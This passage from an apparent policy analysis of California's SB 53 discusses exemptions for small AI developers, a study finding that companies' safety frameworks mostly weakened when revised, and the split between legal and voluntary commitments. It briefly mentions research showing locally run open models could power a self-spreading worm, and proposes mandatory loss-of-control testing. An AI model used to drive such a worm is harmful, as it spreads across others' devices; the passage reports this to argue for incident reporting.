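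The burden on small companies looks modest in the United States, because SB 53 requires little of developers with less than $500 million in revenue and nothing of those below the computing threshold. But the exemptions also leave out models that can be misused. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this to argue that open models and AI agents need independent incident reporting as well.

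Large companies may welcome stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the Hugging Face attack it said the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law could also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. This possible motive is a reason to look closely at where lawmakers set the thresholds, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

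### Whether companies promise less when promises bind them

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, the easiest way to avoid a fine is to promise less. Tern's maker might replace "we will have an outside organisation test every new model" with "we may seek outside input where appropriate". The company would find it almost impossible to break the second promise, but readers would learn very little from it.

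*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Among the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the number and the dates, and its announcement described the revised ability levels as "sharpened".

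The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, slightly under half of all the changes weakened a framework. Counting changes also treats a minor new procedure as equal to the loss of an important safeguard, so neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. When they gave some explanation for a revision, they failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but it did not publish one for its largest revision, which loosened its unilateral commitments.

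The law does not seem to have started this trend:

| Versions published | Changed commitments that became weaker | Material changes the company did not clearly identify |
|---|---|---|
| Before SB 53 took effect | 78% | 60% |
| After SB 53 took effect | 72% | 67% |

Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The comparison is also imperfect because companies knew by September 2025 that the law was coming and could have weakened their promises in advance. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, though repeat checks with other models gave similar overall results.

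SB 53 requires a company to justify a change, but the company can do so in general terms without listing what it changed. The EU's Code asks for a changelog but has the same gap. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, because the company already has both versions.

Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones, which allows them to publish an ambitious policy while writing a more cautious one for the regulator. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers specific legal obligations. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

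OpenAI complicates this explanation, because it promised a rating for loss of control in its legal document but not in its voluntary one. Keeping the two documents separate may not fully protect a company either. SB 53 forbids a developer from making misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim in a voluntary document could also break the law.

Lawmakers could limit developers' incentive to promise less by writing some requirements into law. For instance, they could require every large developer to test its models for loss of control before release and publish the results. A company could then no longer avoid this duty by leaving it out of its own framework.
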